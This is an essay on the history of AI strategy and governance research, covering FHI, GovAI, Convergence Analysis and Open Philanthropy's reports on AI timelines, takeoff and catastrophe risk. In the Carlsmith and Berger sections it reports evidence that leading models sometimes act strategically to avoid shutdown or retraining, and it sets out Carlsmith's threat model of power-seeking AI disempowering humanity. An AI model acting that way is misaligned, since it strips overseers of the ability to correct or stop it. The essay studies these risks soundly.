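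As in Muehlhauser's day, there were plenty of volunteers. At the end of 2016 the Global Politics of AI Research Group, which Carrick Flynn of FHI had set up with Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers. Farquhar put its spending for the year at $20,000. People who wanted to do the work lacked salaries, training and senior researchers to supervise them. Flynn soon argued that the bottleneck was disentanglement research. By the end of 2018 FHI had announced doctoral scholarships and a programme for early-career researchers, much as Farquhar had advised.

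### How AI strategy became AI governance

At the end of 2016, FHI still called the subject "AI strategy" and planned to focus on it even more. It also planned to recruit a leading international relations specialist from an American university, a description that fitted Dafoe. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe called for urgent research on "AI grand strategy", but the programme that began at Oxford that year was called the Governance of AI Program. In 2018 it became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), with Dafoe as director. GovAI names the Oxford programme and the Yale group as its two predecessors, and the Future of Life Institute described it as the main research programme to have evolved from SAIRC.

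According to GovAI's annual report, the word "Center" was partly meant to signal growth. The group had five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates. Dafoe had spoken of "almost a dozen of us" in 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, presumably counting some of the affiliates. The report gives no reason for preferring "governance" to "strategy", and people used both words for years. In 2018 the Future of Life Institute said the programme was "focused on strategy", and Dafoe titled a 2019 set of slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*.

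The group attracted attention quickly. Brundage had helped to organise a workshop on malicious uses of AI for SAIRC, and he led a report on the subject that more than 50 news outlets covered. Jeffrey Ding's study of China's AI plans led to an invitation to lecture to policymakers in Washington. Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. GovAI said in its *About us* that it advised governments and industry leaders on AI strategy. It did not name a decision that changed because of these contacts.

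### What Dafoe's agenda kept and what it left out

In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) set out the new field's questions. He defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, which is close to what others had been calling strategy. He divided it into three parts: the technical landscape, or what AI could do and when; AI politics, or how companies, governments and the public would compete over it; and ideal governance, or what they would build if they could cooperate. He compared this to planning a new city, with the technical landscape corresponding to the strength and price of steel, AI politics to the rival aims of developers and residents, and ideal governance to the master plan.

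Dafoe kept much of the older work. He opened the technical part by asking whether AI would improve suddenly across many tasks at once, since that would make most research on the order in which abilities arrive a waste. He retained Bostrom's question of whether one group could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world, and referred readers to four chapters of *Superintelligence* for an overview. He also asked whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead.

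He treated the difficulty of making AI safe as a political question too. In his easy case, preventing catastrophe adds 1% to 10% to the cost of developing a system, in the medium case 10% to 100%, and in the hard case more than that. If safety adds 5% and a small lead over competitors is worth little, developers can afford to be careful, and ordinary regulation may be enough. If safety doubles the cost and whoever is first gains enormous wealth or power, every developer is under pressure to skip it, and preventing disaster may take institutions that don't exist yet. Technical researchers would have to estimate the cost before anyone could know how drastic the political response needed to be.

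Dafoe covered much more of the politics than MIRI and FHI had, adding inequality, surveillance, public opinion, trade and arms control. He sketched four kinds of international agency, from one that only set safety standards to one that controlled the development of dangerous AI. He thought states would find it hard to agree on what an AI treaty required, to verify that others were complying, and to resist cheating, though a shared fear of catastrophe might still lead them to cooperate.

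Dafoe did not rank the research questions. He told readers not to expect strong advice on which work to prioritise, and said this was deliberate. He advised researchers to look for questions that were important, tractable, neglected and suited to their skills, and his simplest rule was to start with whatever most interested them. That is sensible advice for filling out a new academic field, but it is less useful to a funder who has to choose between two projects.

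Dafoe's agenda also left out some earlier questions. In a footnote, he allowed that technical safety and governance could be treated as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories of the work needed to build beneficial AI. Under that division, the question of how to split money between them belongs to neither category. He suggested that AI might be the century's most important global issue but did not compare it with other candidates, such as engineered pandemics. The agenda has no section on brain emulation, which Bostrom had discussed at length, or on the moral status of digital minds.

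### A mature field or a missing job

On one reading, strategy had matured, and its central questions were now part of a field that political scientists, economists and lawyers recognised and could make careers in. Dafoe wanted to recruit such people instead of "trying to reinvent good governance". Later usage supports this reading. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, includes mapping the "strategic parameters" of AI development in the field's first line of work, and its companion, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, treats strategy as a term within governance.

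On the other reading, the change of name drew people away from the broadest questions. Dafoe used "transformative AI" for anything that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, a lower bar than change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so that researchers in his field could join a wider conversation. He conceded in a footnote that a broader definition might distract them from the most important effects and dilute their efforts. He also called ideal governance, which includes asking what humanity should want from AI, the least developed of his three parts. The projects Leung described in 2018 were on China, relations between companies and governments, technology races, and the distribution of AI talent and hardware.

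Spending figures also support this, though weakly. Farquhar's figures show FHI's strategy spending outside SAIRC falling from $800,000 in 2015 to $700,000 in 2016, while SAIRC's rose from $130,000 to $500,000. He expected FHI's spending outside SAIRC to rise to $1.3 million in 2017, but called his forecasts for that year a very loose guess.

It is hard to find anyone who moved from the broad questions to governance in these years. Bostrom and Ord were still working on the broad questions at FHI. Four of the ten publications that GovAI highlighted for 2018 dealt with humanity's long-term prospects or the field as a whole, including Bostrom's paper on whether some future invention might destroy civilisation by default. But few people had ever had the job of comparing the broad questions with one another, and when funding came, most of the new posts were for other work.

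## The argument that strategy research should come first, 2017 to 2019

While most of the new money went to governance and technical work, a few people argued that the broad questions had to come first. Carrick Flynn argued this about AI in 2017, and three writers from Convergence Analysis extended the argument to all existential risks in 2019. Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and was managing its AI strategy programme. He kept meeting talented people whom the field could not use, and he tried to explain why in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017).

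### Flynn's case for waiting

He first explained that deciding what governments should do about advanced AI requires knowing whether one group or many will control it, how the technology will develop, how openness in research affects an AI race, and how rival states could come to trust each other. He described these questions as overlapping, poorly defined, and outside most existing disciplines.

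Ben Garfinkel, who read a draft, gave the example of how AI might progress. It might improve steadily, as machinery did in the industrial revolution, or jump from roughly its 2017 level to beyond human ability at nearly everything, but more likely it would do neither. With a good list of such scenarios, researchers could say which ones a policy would help in. Garfinkel thought the field was nowhere near being able to do this. Even people who had argued about the subject for years, such as Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, had trouble explaining to one another exactly what they expected.

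Flynn thought very few people could sort out questions like these. He compared the ability to an aptitude for languages or mechanics, and thought that people with other talents did not reliably have it. He had tried such work and failed, and had watched much smarter people struggle with it. The only good sign that someone could do it was that they had already done it, which made recruiting very hard. His example of someone with the ability was Bostrom, whose work he could admire as he would a great novel, but had no idea how to produce.

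Everyone else's work depended on those few researchers. Once they had clarified a question, others could study it and use the findings to choose a strategy and develop policies. Many people could then work to get governments and companies to adopt those policies. Until that happened, policy work was mostly on hold.

Flynn opposed guessing in the meantime because early steps are hard to take back. People who have just lobbied for a law will struggle to pass its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. He did not know whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, or whether they should set up national AI laboratories. He did not trust the usual political instincts either. He had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that government regulation and wide public attention to AI's dangers might do harm, and that invasive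 surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might do good.

He made three exceptions, saying that governments could safely fund safety research, commit themselves to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that governments run joint research projects in neutral countries. Miles Brundage answered in the endnotes that big new projects might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise developers who agreed to inspections. Both men thought arms races were bad, but neither could say which policy would prevent one, which gives some support to Flynn's point.

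So most readers would have to wait. Flynn advised them to build up their skills in the meantime and take influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, from which they could act at short notice. They might have little time to act between getting the answers and the arrival of powerful AI. He wanted to hear immediately from people who could disentangle questions and from specialists in subjects such as Chinese politics or forecasting. Administrators were also scarce, and FHI alone had four operations posts to fill within months.

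### What his readers objected to

Waiting makes sense only if research can answer the questions before other people settle the policies. One commenter, who wrote as a policy insider, doubted that it could. China had published a national AI strategy a few months earlier, and think tanks in Washington were already hiring. In the commenter's view, if strategists held back, less careful people would write the policies and gain influence by being early. The commenter also thought that publishing a proposal gets other people to work on it, and that a reversible mistake does less harm when made early. Flynn's premise that early choices are hard to undo also supports the commenter's side, since it gives strategists a reason to be present when governments make those choices.

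Another reader objected to the method, arguing that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and that people mostly learn how such organisations behave by working inside them. The reader, who knew the medical establishment well, wrote that if ten smart effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) drew up a tidy set of hypotheses about it, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that a veteran could refute in minutes. On this view, the field was short of people with high-level operational experience, and newcomers should work in or with the institutions that mattered.

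The objection is strong for questions such as how a ministry would respond to a draft treaty, or whether a company would keep a promise to slow down. It is weaker for Garfinkel's question, because nobody has years of experience with AI more capable than people. Flynn and this critic gave similar career advice, since Flynn also wanted most people to go into government. But he expected them to carry out a strategy others had worked out, while the critic expected them to discover much of the strategy there.

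Several readers wanted to know what disentanglement looked like. One had searched the MIRI and FHI websites for the word, found nothing, and asked for three good examples with a short summary of each. Another suggested that Bostrom design a one- or two-page essay test so that people who enjoyed such puzzles could find out whether they were good at them. These requests were fair, because Flynn gave no way to judge the quality of disentanglement except to say that good work was easy to recognise once somebody had done it.

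He also did not say how anyone would know when the picture was clear enough to act on, so his advice to hold back had no end date. Four years later the picture was still unclear. Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, reported hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people about which goals to pursue. They disagreed even on whether slower AI progress would be safer, and he thought there might be less agreement than a few years before. He had come close to the medical critic's position, and advised most people who wanted to do strategy research to work first in a government or a leading AI company, ideally both. In late 2022 MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), in *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, sent questions about strategy to 229 people in the field, and 107 replied. The organisers still described limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

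### "No longer endorsed"

Flynn's post is now headed "No longer endorsed" but gives no reason. A reader asked him for an updated assessment three years after publication and got no answer in the comments.

Flynn later moved much closer to the concrete policy work he had described as stalled. According to CSET's staff profile, *Carrick Flynn*, he was founding assistant director of GovAI and then a research fellow at CSET, a Washington think tank, where he worked on national security, technology law and AI policy. CSET's studies of the semiconductor supply chain were also among the few pieces of research since 2015 that Muehlhauser had found especially useful for thinking about strategy. In that case, detailed policy research helped clarify strategy, although Flynn had expected mostly that strategy research would help policy research.

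The label may mean that Flynn had changed his mind about the bottleneck, or only that the post was out of date, since it urged people to apply for jobs by 29 September 2017.

### Convergence's levels of research

In June 2019, Rozendal and colleagues cited Flynn as evidence that people working on existential risk did not yet know what to do about it. Their article was also meant to explain why Convergence should exist, so they had an interest in the conclusion. They divided the work of deciding what to do into levels, each of which provides input to the next.

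| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we value? | Ethics that leads to the goal of minimising existential risk |
| Strategy | Given the goal, how can we best achieve it? | How to divide money and people among the risks, given their size and timing |
| Tactics | Given the plan, how should we carry it out? | How to build trust between the US and Chinese governments over AI |
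| Implementation | (no research question) | Trying to change the minds of the people who matter |

Two other kinds of research support all the levels. Informing research finds out what the world is like, such as how soon human-level AI might arrive. Improvement research produces better methods, often by borrowing from economics, mathematics or the philosophy of science. The paper leans towards counting informing research as strategy research when a strategist does it to choose between plans, but acknowledges that a narrower definition would cover only making plans.

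People who skip the strategy level still act on an unexamined strategy. The paper's example is the assumption that if something seems important, one should persuade influential people of it. Acting on that assumption can do harm if the message reaches the wrong people, or if it is so clumsy that the right people stop listening. Facts are also less useful without a strategy. For example, someone who learns of a better way to write genes can't tell what to do about it without some idea of how it would change the risks.

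In a follow-up post, Convergence Analysis split strategy research into four tasks: mapping possible actions and their consequences, combining actions into strategies, modelling what each strategy would cause, and choosing between strategies. The post used biosecurity to show why researchers should combine actions into strategies before choosing what to do. Funding doctorates, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than separately, and the order matters, so ranking them individually would be misleading.

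A commenter found this intuitive and asked what was new. Michael Aird, one of the contributors, replied that good models, such as supply and demand, often seem obvious, but that spelling them out can lead to conclusions that are not obvious. He thought mapping had probably produced some of effective altruism's biggest successes, such as noticing that AI safety, or famine after a nuclear war, might deserve attention. But his examples were older than the framework, so they don't show that it helps people identify new priorities.

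### When strategy research pays, and when it does harm

Rozendal and colleagues wrote that strategy research makes the most sense when a community knows roughly what it wants, is unlikely to change that goal much on further reflection, and is still unsure how to reach it. They thought existential risk met all three conditions. People agreed that they wanted less of it but disagreed about when AI might take off, how the total risk was divided among causes, and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. Different answers to these questions would imply quite different priorities.

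They also urged caution, arguing that acting without a strategy can backfire in ways that are hard to predict or reverse. Strategic advice, they thought, is safer because it is general and far from execution, so other people have time to catch mistakes. They first wrote that "interacting" with the world was risky at this stage. Siebe Rozendal withdrew the word after a critic pointed out that someone can learn a lot about a government by interviewing officials or working there, without pushing for anything. He still thought it was dangerous to try to change things.

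The research also had to be affordable, and others had to have the time and the will to act on it. These requirements were harder to meet. MIRI had already found that useful evidence on such questions was very expensive. In *Should marginal longtermist donations support fundamental or intervention research*, Aird (2020) guessed with 90% confidence that broad research into how the world works would take, on average, 2 to 60 years longer to produce benefits than research on particular interventions. He was still moderately confident that the next million dollars should go to broad research. He had spent about eight hours on the question and noted that his answer matched what he would have guessed beforehand.

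A delay of decades matters a great deal if AI is the main risk. Rozendal and colleagues accepted that the sooner people expected something like human-level AI, the more sense it made to act on their best guess. But they were very unsure when it would arrive and reluctant to act as if it were close, partly because hurried measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often did lasting damage. They also accepted that strategists might sometimes have to step in early, for example when a government was about to adopt a bad AI policy that would be hard to reverse.

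They conceded that strategy research can do harm in three ways. It can uncover dangerous knowledge, since a list of ways civilisation might end may give somebody ideas, and published plans may help opponents block them. It can waste money and talent, and they thought it very likely that a number of projects would. It can also confuse people, because poor work makes good work harder to find, and strategists who exaggerate how little anyone knows may discourage careful people from acting and so leave the lead to reckless ones.

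That last danger applies to the article's own advice. A company or government that doesn't worry about existential risk is unlikely to read an essay urging restraint, so the restraint would fall mostly on those who do worry. The article acknowledges this problem but does not say how much uncertainty would be too much to admit.

### The S-curve

Rozendal and colleagues expected the total value of research at each level to follow an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Early on, researchers are still unsure about the level above, so they may spend years on questions that turn out not to matter, and they have to disentangle problems before they can solve them. Later, each good answer raises several new questions, and progress speeds up. Eventually researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable, and work one level down becomes more valuable. Their rule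 was to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", and in 2019 they thought that level was strategy. They would still have put a little money into tactics and implementation, partly because trying things out can reveal gaps in a strategy.

They gave no equation, but a standard one illustrates the idea:

V(x) = 1 / (1 + e^-(x-5))

Here x is the effort spent so far, in arbitrary units, and V is the share of the field's total possible value that this effort has produced. The return on a little more effort is the slope of the curve, V × (1 − V).

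| Effort so far (x) | Value so far (V) | Slope | Slope after one more unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.197 |
| 8 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.018 |

The slope is the same at x = 2 as at x = 8, and at both points it is less than a fifth as steep as in the middle. A funder who knows only that strategists are producing little can't tell whether 95% of the field's value is still to come or only 5%. The funder could therefore make the mistake of closing the field at x = 2, when most of its value is still to come, or of doubling its budget at x = 8, when there is little left to gain.

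Knowing V would settle the matter, but V is a share of an unknown total. The funder can instead watch whether returns are rising or falling. One more unit of effort more than doubles the slope at x = 2 and cuts it by more than half at x = 8. In practice, this comparison needs two measurements some years apart, and returns in this field are difficult to measure even once. Real research also may not follow this curve. If the big questions can't be answered, returns could stay low throughout.

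### Daniel's objection

Max Daniel, a researcher who had thought a lot about which work on the long-term future was most useful, replied to Rozendal and colleagues in the comments. He was the critic who compared reducing strategic uncertainty to executives debating in a meeting. He believed that many crucial considerations remained undiscovered, but that the kind of research Convergence proposed had already found almost all the ones it reliably could. He thought the remaining questions were either intractable or answerable only by people who knew a particular institution or problem intimately. As evidence, he said that, given what FHI and others had spent on strategy research, he would have expected to be able to name more valuable results from the previous five years.

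He was more hopeful about strategy work tied closely to a decision, such as research that immediately helped Open Philanthropy divide up its money. He also listed cheap factual projects that he would have paid for himself, including better data on AI research spending and interviews with US officials about how they understood AI.

David Kristoffersson agreed that nobody could do useful strategy research without any data or knowledge of tactics. But he thought a modest amount of both would be enough, and that people had only begun to work out which facts they needed. Daniel pointed out that they were now making different predictions, and that Convergence could prove him wrong "by delivering valuable strategy research outputs within the next few years." Kristoffersson hoped to do so sooner, but added that foundational research might take time to produce results. This caveat made the challenge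 harder to settle, because a lack of results by any given date could mean that the work needed longer.

On the curve above, Daniel placed strategy research near x = 8 and Convergence placed it much nearer x = 2. Both positions predict low returns, so FHI's record could not show which was right. Knowing whether important ideas were arriving faster or more slowly than before would have helped. Daniel asked almost exactly that in August 2020 in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy*, which invited readers to name major insights first found since 2015. To show what counted as major, he gave earlier examples, such as the idea that human activity poses a greater risk of extinction than nature does.

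One reply said there had been none at that level, but many smaller ones, and that these accounted for most of the value. For instance, views of AI had become more varied. In 2015 most people in the community worked from one picture of AI, associated with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but by 2020 they also discussed how fast AI would take off and whether it would behave as a single agent. Another respondent suggested several candidates, including efforts to reduce the long-term risk from malevolent people.

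These answers partly support Daniel. A field can discover only once that AI might be as important as the industrial revolution, so anyone who counts insights of that size will find most of them near the start, however useful the later work is. A later post, *Are longtermist ideas getting harder to find*, has the same difficulty. It searched a collection called *Essays on Longtermism* (longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority) for new ideas that would change what people should do, and found surprisingly few. The post acknowledged that this was a demanding standard, though some proposals made since 2023 may meet it.

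By 2020 Daniel wanted to change how people did the research more than how much of it they did. He thought individuals had already found most of the easy insights, and that the field should become more like a science, in which specialists answer narrow questions thoroughly and build on one another's results. He preferred ten careful studies of parts of a question to ten quick opinions on the whole, even if eight of the studies proved useless, because other people could use the remaining two. As an example, he mentioned the economic historians who compiled figures for past growth, presumably without expecting them to be used in arguments about whether AI would transform the economy this century. If he was right, a funder should be wary of paying one more generalist to look for the next great reversal, but a team of specialists might be worth funding.

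### What Convergence went on to publish

Convergence Analysis later narrowed its subject from existential risk in general to AI. It reintroduced itself as a think tank with a team of ten and programmes on scenarios, governance and public awareness. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, published in March 2025, counts 20 articles for the organisation's first full year with the new team.

The scenario programme came closest to the work promised in the 2019 article. In June 2024 its researchers complained that people in AI governance rarely said what success would look like, and set out three "theories of victory": an international moratorium on AI, oversight by a powerful "AI Leviathan", and faster development of defensive technology. In December they and a co-author from Polaris Ventures compared cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage, and a global moratorium. They asked how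 each would fare depending on when AI arrived and how hard alignment proved. The comparison was much like what Garfinkel had wanted in 2017, when he hoped researchers would one day be able to say in which scenarios a policy would help.

Much of the governance programme was tactics research under Convergence's classification. Its staff wrote about registers of AI models and AI chips, and about how the US government might gradually take more control of AI companies. They organised a conference where 25 economists, forecasters and policy experts worked through three scenarios for 2030. Convergence also produced a 352-page book and 23 podcast episodes for the general public.

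The shift towards tactics has several possible explanations. It fits the S-curve model, in which work moves down a level as a field matures, and it is roughly what Daniel had recommended. Funding may also have contributed. The Future of Life Institute gave $357,000 of the roughly $800,000 that Convergence Analysis raised in 2024, or about 45%, all of it earmarked for the conference and a call for proposals on the concentration of power.

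Convergence said in a review that its advice "directly informed" a rule, proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, that would have required developers of powerful AI to report to the government. Elsewhere in the same review, it said only that it had been consulted on the rule. It also said that the drafters of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had adopted some of its recommendations and wording. Without a statement from the officials, these claims are evidence that Convergence had contact with them, but not that they acknowledged its influence. Its proposal for a chip register, written with researchers from the RAND Corporation and two other think tanks, reached the House Foreign Affairs Committee and went no further.

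Outside evidence suggests that other strategists used the work. The European think tank CFG reported that it sought informal feedback from Convergence's scenario programme while writing its own scenarios, and took part in a study group that Convergence founded.

Whether any of this proves Daniel wrong depends on how strictly one reads his challenge. He asked for valuable strategy research, and the comparison of three plans arguably qualifies, though it came five years later. But his underlying claim was about crucial considerations, and the best candidate for one is in a January 2025 paper by Convergence's researchers. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence also imply that the race would be extremely dangerous, so cooperation with other countries is the better choice. Anyone who accepts this has to reverse a major goal. However, the argument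 is a sharper form of a worry that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had modelled in 2013, and Daniel had asked for new insights.

In March 2025 Convergence Analysis's largest project was the "AGI Social Contract", a set of essays and research fellowships on economic policy for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. It was also studying how to keep countries from escalating an AI race. Convergence had changed its view of how much time was left since 2019, and now thought that AGI might arrive within five years and that ordinary academic research, advocacy and think-tank work might then no longer be effective. It had begun exploratory research on what to do in that case. Its funding was due to run out in June 2025, and it needed $440,000 to keep operating until the end of the year.

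## Strategy research inside a funder, Open Philanthropy, 2016 to 2026

Strategists at Open Philanthropy worked inside a funder, unlike those at Convergence, which had to keep raising money to survive. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Research done at Open Philanthropy could directly shape its budget, the arrangement Max Daniel had thought most promising.

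Open Philanthropy committed to AI before it had a strategy team. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10%. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the current chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), quotes that forecast and calls it and the early grants "very prescient". Those grants included $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million over five years to launch CSET, the Washington think tank. But outsiders who did not already trust Karnofsky and his advisers had little detailed analysis to check.

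### A team to test the funder's own beliefs

In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced a new line of work called "worldview investigations". Staff would pick debatable beliefs that strongly affected how the funder divided its money among causes, study the arguments on both sides, and write them up so that outsiders could criticise them. His example was the belief that transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036. In 2018 the funder had already decided to hold more money in reserve, instead of expanding its budgets, until it was more confident about its priorities.

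Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls that the team modeled its work on GiveWell's public analyses of malaria nets. The team wanted a thoughtful reader who distrusted the staff to be able to follow the reasoning and either accept it or point to the mistake. It expected few people to read that closely, but thought the possibility would keep its own thinking honest. Someone summed up the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad", meaning that transformative AI might arrive early, develop quickly, change the economy enormously, and cause a catastrophe.

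Nick Beckstead, who had written the dissertation on shaping the far future, led the work at first, with several colleagues. Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined full-time at the start of 2019 and later took over. Ajeya Cotra had been at the funder since 2016. Tom Davidson, a former science teacher and data scientist, arrived in January 2020, and Lukas Finnveden came from FHI in September 2022. These last four wrote most of the team's best-known work on AI. The economist David Roodman contributed a report on long-run growth without formally belonging to the team. The team stayed very small while the funder as a whole grew from just over 40 people in early 2020 to nearly 150 at the end of 2024.

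The funder usually gave each question to one of its own analysts. That person had to learn several academic literatures without expecting to become an expert in any, ask specialists for comments, and repeatedly decide whether a sub-question deserved an afternoon or several weeks. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that this had been much harder than expected, even though he had expected it to be hard. The team had begun with several questions about AI but dropped all except timelines. He still found it very hard to hire people for this work. According to Karnofsky in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, the first reports came out in 2020 and early 2021, and the team then turned to the risks from AI.

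### Cotra's estimate from biology

In a draft report of September 2020, Cotra started by asking how much computation developers would need to train a transformative system if they had to use the methods of 2020. Nobody had built one, so Cotra looked to biology for comparisons.

The lowest estimate came from one human childhood and early adulthood. Carlsmith had separately estimated that about 10^15 operations per second would probably be enough to match the brain. Thirty years is roughly 10^9 seconds, so a person reaches adulthood on about

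10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations.

The highest estimate was based on evolution. Adding up the activity of every nervous system in the history of animal life gives about 10^41 operations, 10^17 times the lowest estimate. Cotra's estimates between these extremes were for an artificial network about as large as the brain, and varied with how much experience the network needed for each lesson. Cotra weighted the estimates by plausibility, then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, how fast better algorithms would reduce the computing needed, and how much developers would spend. The median date was about 2050.

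Davidson addressed the same question using almost no details of the technology. He treated AI as one ambitious research field among others, estimated how often such fields reach their goal in a given year, and adjusted for the decades AI had already gone without success. His central estimate was about an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, close to Karnofsky's initial 10%.

In August 2022 Cotra moved the median earlier, to about 2040, and put the chance by 2036 at 35%. AI was improving faster than expected, and Cotra now thought that systems able to automate AI research would be enough, since they could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. The original report had also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed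 for language models had halved about every eight months.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected in 2021 that the amount of computation evolution used is a poor guide to how much an engineer needs, and that 2050 was probably too late. Events since then support him on the date. It is less clear that they support his criticism of the method, because Cotra's assumption that algorithms would improve slowly would have pushed the date back whichever biological comparison she used.

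The world economy has not yet changed on the scale of the industrial revolution, so even the original median could still prove right. But Berger, who had long been sceptical of the funder's AI work, wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much better than he had. By November 2026 forecasters were arguing over whether AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

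### Carlsmith's six steps to catastrophe

In an April 2021 draft report, Carlsmith estimated how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He focused on systems that can plan, understand their situation, and outperform people at important tasks such as science or persuasion. He broke the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

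| Claim | Probability if the earlier claims hold | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
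| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His overall estimate was therefore about 5%. The layout lets readers who disagree see which claims they dispute. For example, someone who thinks the third claim is 80% likely and accepts his other estimates gets just over 10%.

The funder collected written reviews from philosophers, forecasters and AI safety researchers, and Carlsmith published them. The reviewers' estimates ranged from a tiny fraction of 1% to more than 75%. Nate Soares of MIRI, at the top of that range, argued that the format lowered the answer because people hesitate to give any single step a probability near 100%, so each added step makes the product smaller. His concern about the 5% estimate is fair, although a critic with a very low estimate could use the same table to show which step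 seemed far-fetched. The reviews exposed the team's reasoning to criticism, as the team had intended, but did not bring the reviewers much closer to agreement.

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. In his farewell post of November 2025, he gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, because the later one has no deadline and is not limited to power-seeking. He had spent much of 2025 writing out the most promising plan he could find for making superintelligence safe, which made him more pessimistic.

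Some of the early steps look more likely than they did in 2021. Companies are clearly willing to build AI agents, and in March 2025 Berger cited emerging evidence that leading models sometimes acted strategically to avoid being shut down or retrained. That evidence bears on the third and fourth claims, but it is much weaker support for the fifth, which concerns whether people could still stop such behaviour once it did serious harm.

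### Davidson's model of takeoff

Davidson's 2023 report was about the speed of AI takeoff. He defined takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive work in the economy, by value, and AI that could do all of it. That time depends on how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) the second system needs and how fast developers can add it.

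Suppose full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and the supply grows tenfold each year. Going from 20% to full automation would then take four years. But AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work also attracts investment and helps to design chips and algorithms, which speeds up that growth. If the supply grows a hundredfold a year after the first two years, the remaining hundredfold increase takes only one more year, for a total of three. Davidson's model does this calculation continuously, using equations from growth economics and wide ranges for the uncertain quantities.

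His median for takeoff was about three years, with roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than one. The whole transition could therefore happen within one government's term of office. In 2025, at the research group Forethought, Davidson made a stronger claim, putting about a 60% chance on software improvements alone producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, once AI had automated AI research.

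The feedback at the centre of the model has started to appear. Berger's 2026 letter cites Anthropic's coding agent, which helped to build another of the company's products. He also notes that the length of the software tasks AI can complete, as METR measures it, appears to be growing faster. But neither observation shows how much harder the last tasks will be to automate than the first, which Davidson's three-year estimate depends on heavily.

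### Nearcasting

Karnofsky drew the team's work together for a wider audience in a series of essays, *The Most Important Century*. Ezra Klein interviewed him about it for The New York Times (Karnofsky and Berger, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*). By then he thought the case for taking AI seriously was strong enough, and he wanted to know what people should do about it.

In August 2022 he proposed a method he called nearcasting. The strategist assumes that transformative AI will arrive soon, in a world otherwise much like today's, and works out what the main actors should do. He did not have to believe this was the most likely future. The assumption let him discuss existing training methods and companies like those already developing AI, instead of guessing at the technology and politics of 2050.

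In Karnofsky's main scenario, an imaginary company, Magma, expected to be able to build transformative AI within a year by training models on human feedback. It then had six months to two years before a competitor was likely to deploy something similar. He asked how Magma should spend that time. It could test its models for deception, have some AI systems check others, and use early systems to help with safety research. It also had to decide when a cautious release would be less dangerous than leaving the field to a less careful company. A second imaginary organisation, a kind of international monitoring agency, would watch for dangerous projects elsewhere.

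Nearcasting partly answers Carrick Flynn's advice to wait until the big questions were clearer, because it yields a provisional plan that strategists can redo as the facts change. Its weakness is that it assumes the politics of the year it is written. A nearcast from 2022 would have missed much of what governments did about AI in 2023. It also can't help someone choose between preparing for an early arrival and a late one, since it assumes the answer.

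Karnofsky soon began working on the problems he had assigned to Magma. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Karnofsky took leave in March 2023 to work on safety standards that could stop companies from deploying dangerous systems. In April 2024 Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and later joined Anthropic.

### Did the research move money?

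Open Philanthropy meant to use the research. Karnofsky called it "crucial" for dividing money between the long-term future and nearer causes, and for setting priorities among long-term causes. Davidson's Open Philanthropy staff profile described his work on timelines as an input into how much money AI risk should get relative to other areas. These statements come from the funder itself, but they describe the research's purpose rather than its effect. The annual reviews for 2018 to 2022 do not name a grant or a budget that changed because of a report.

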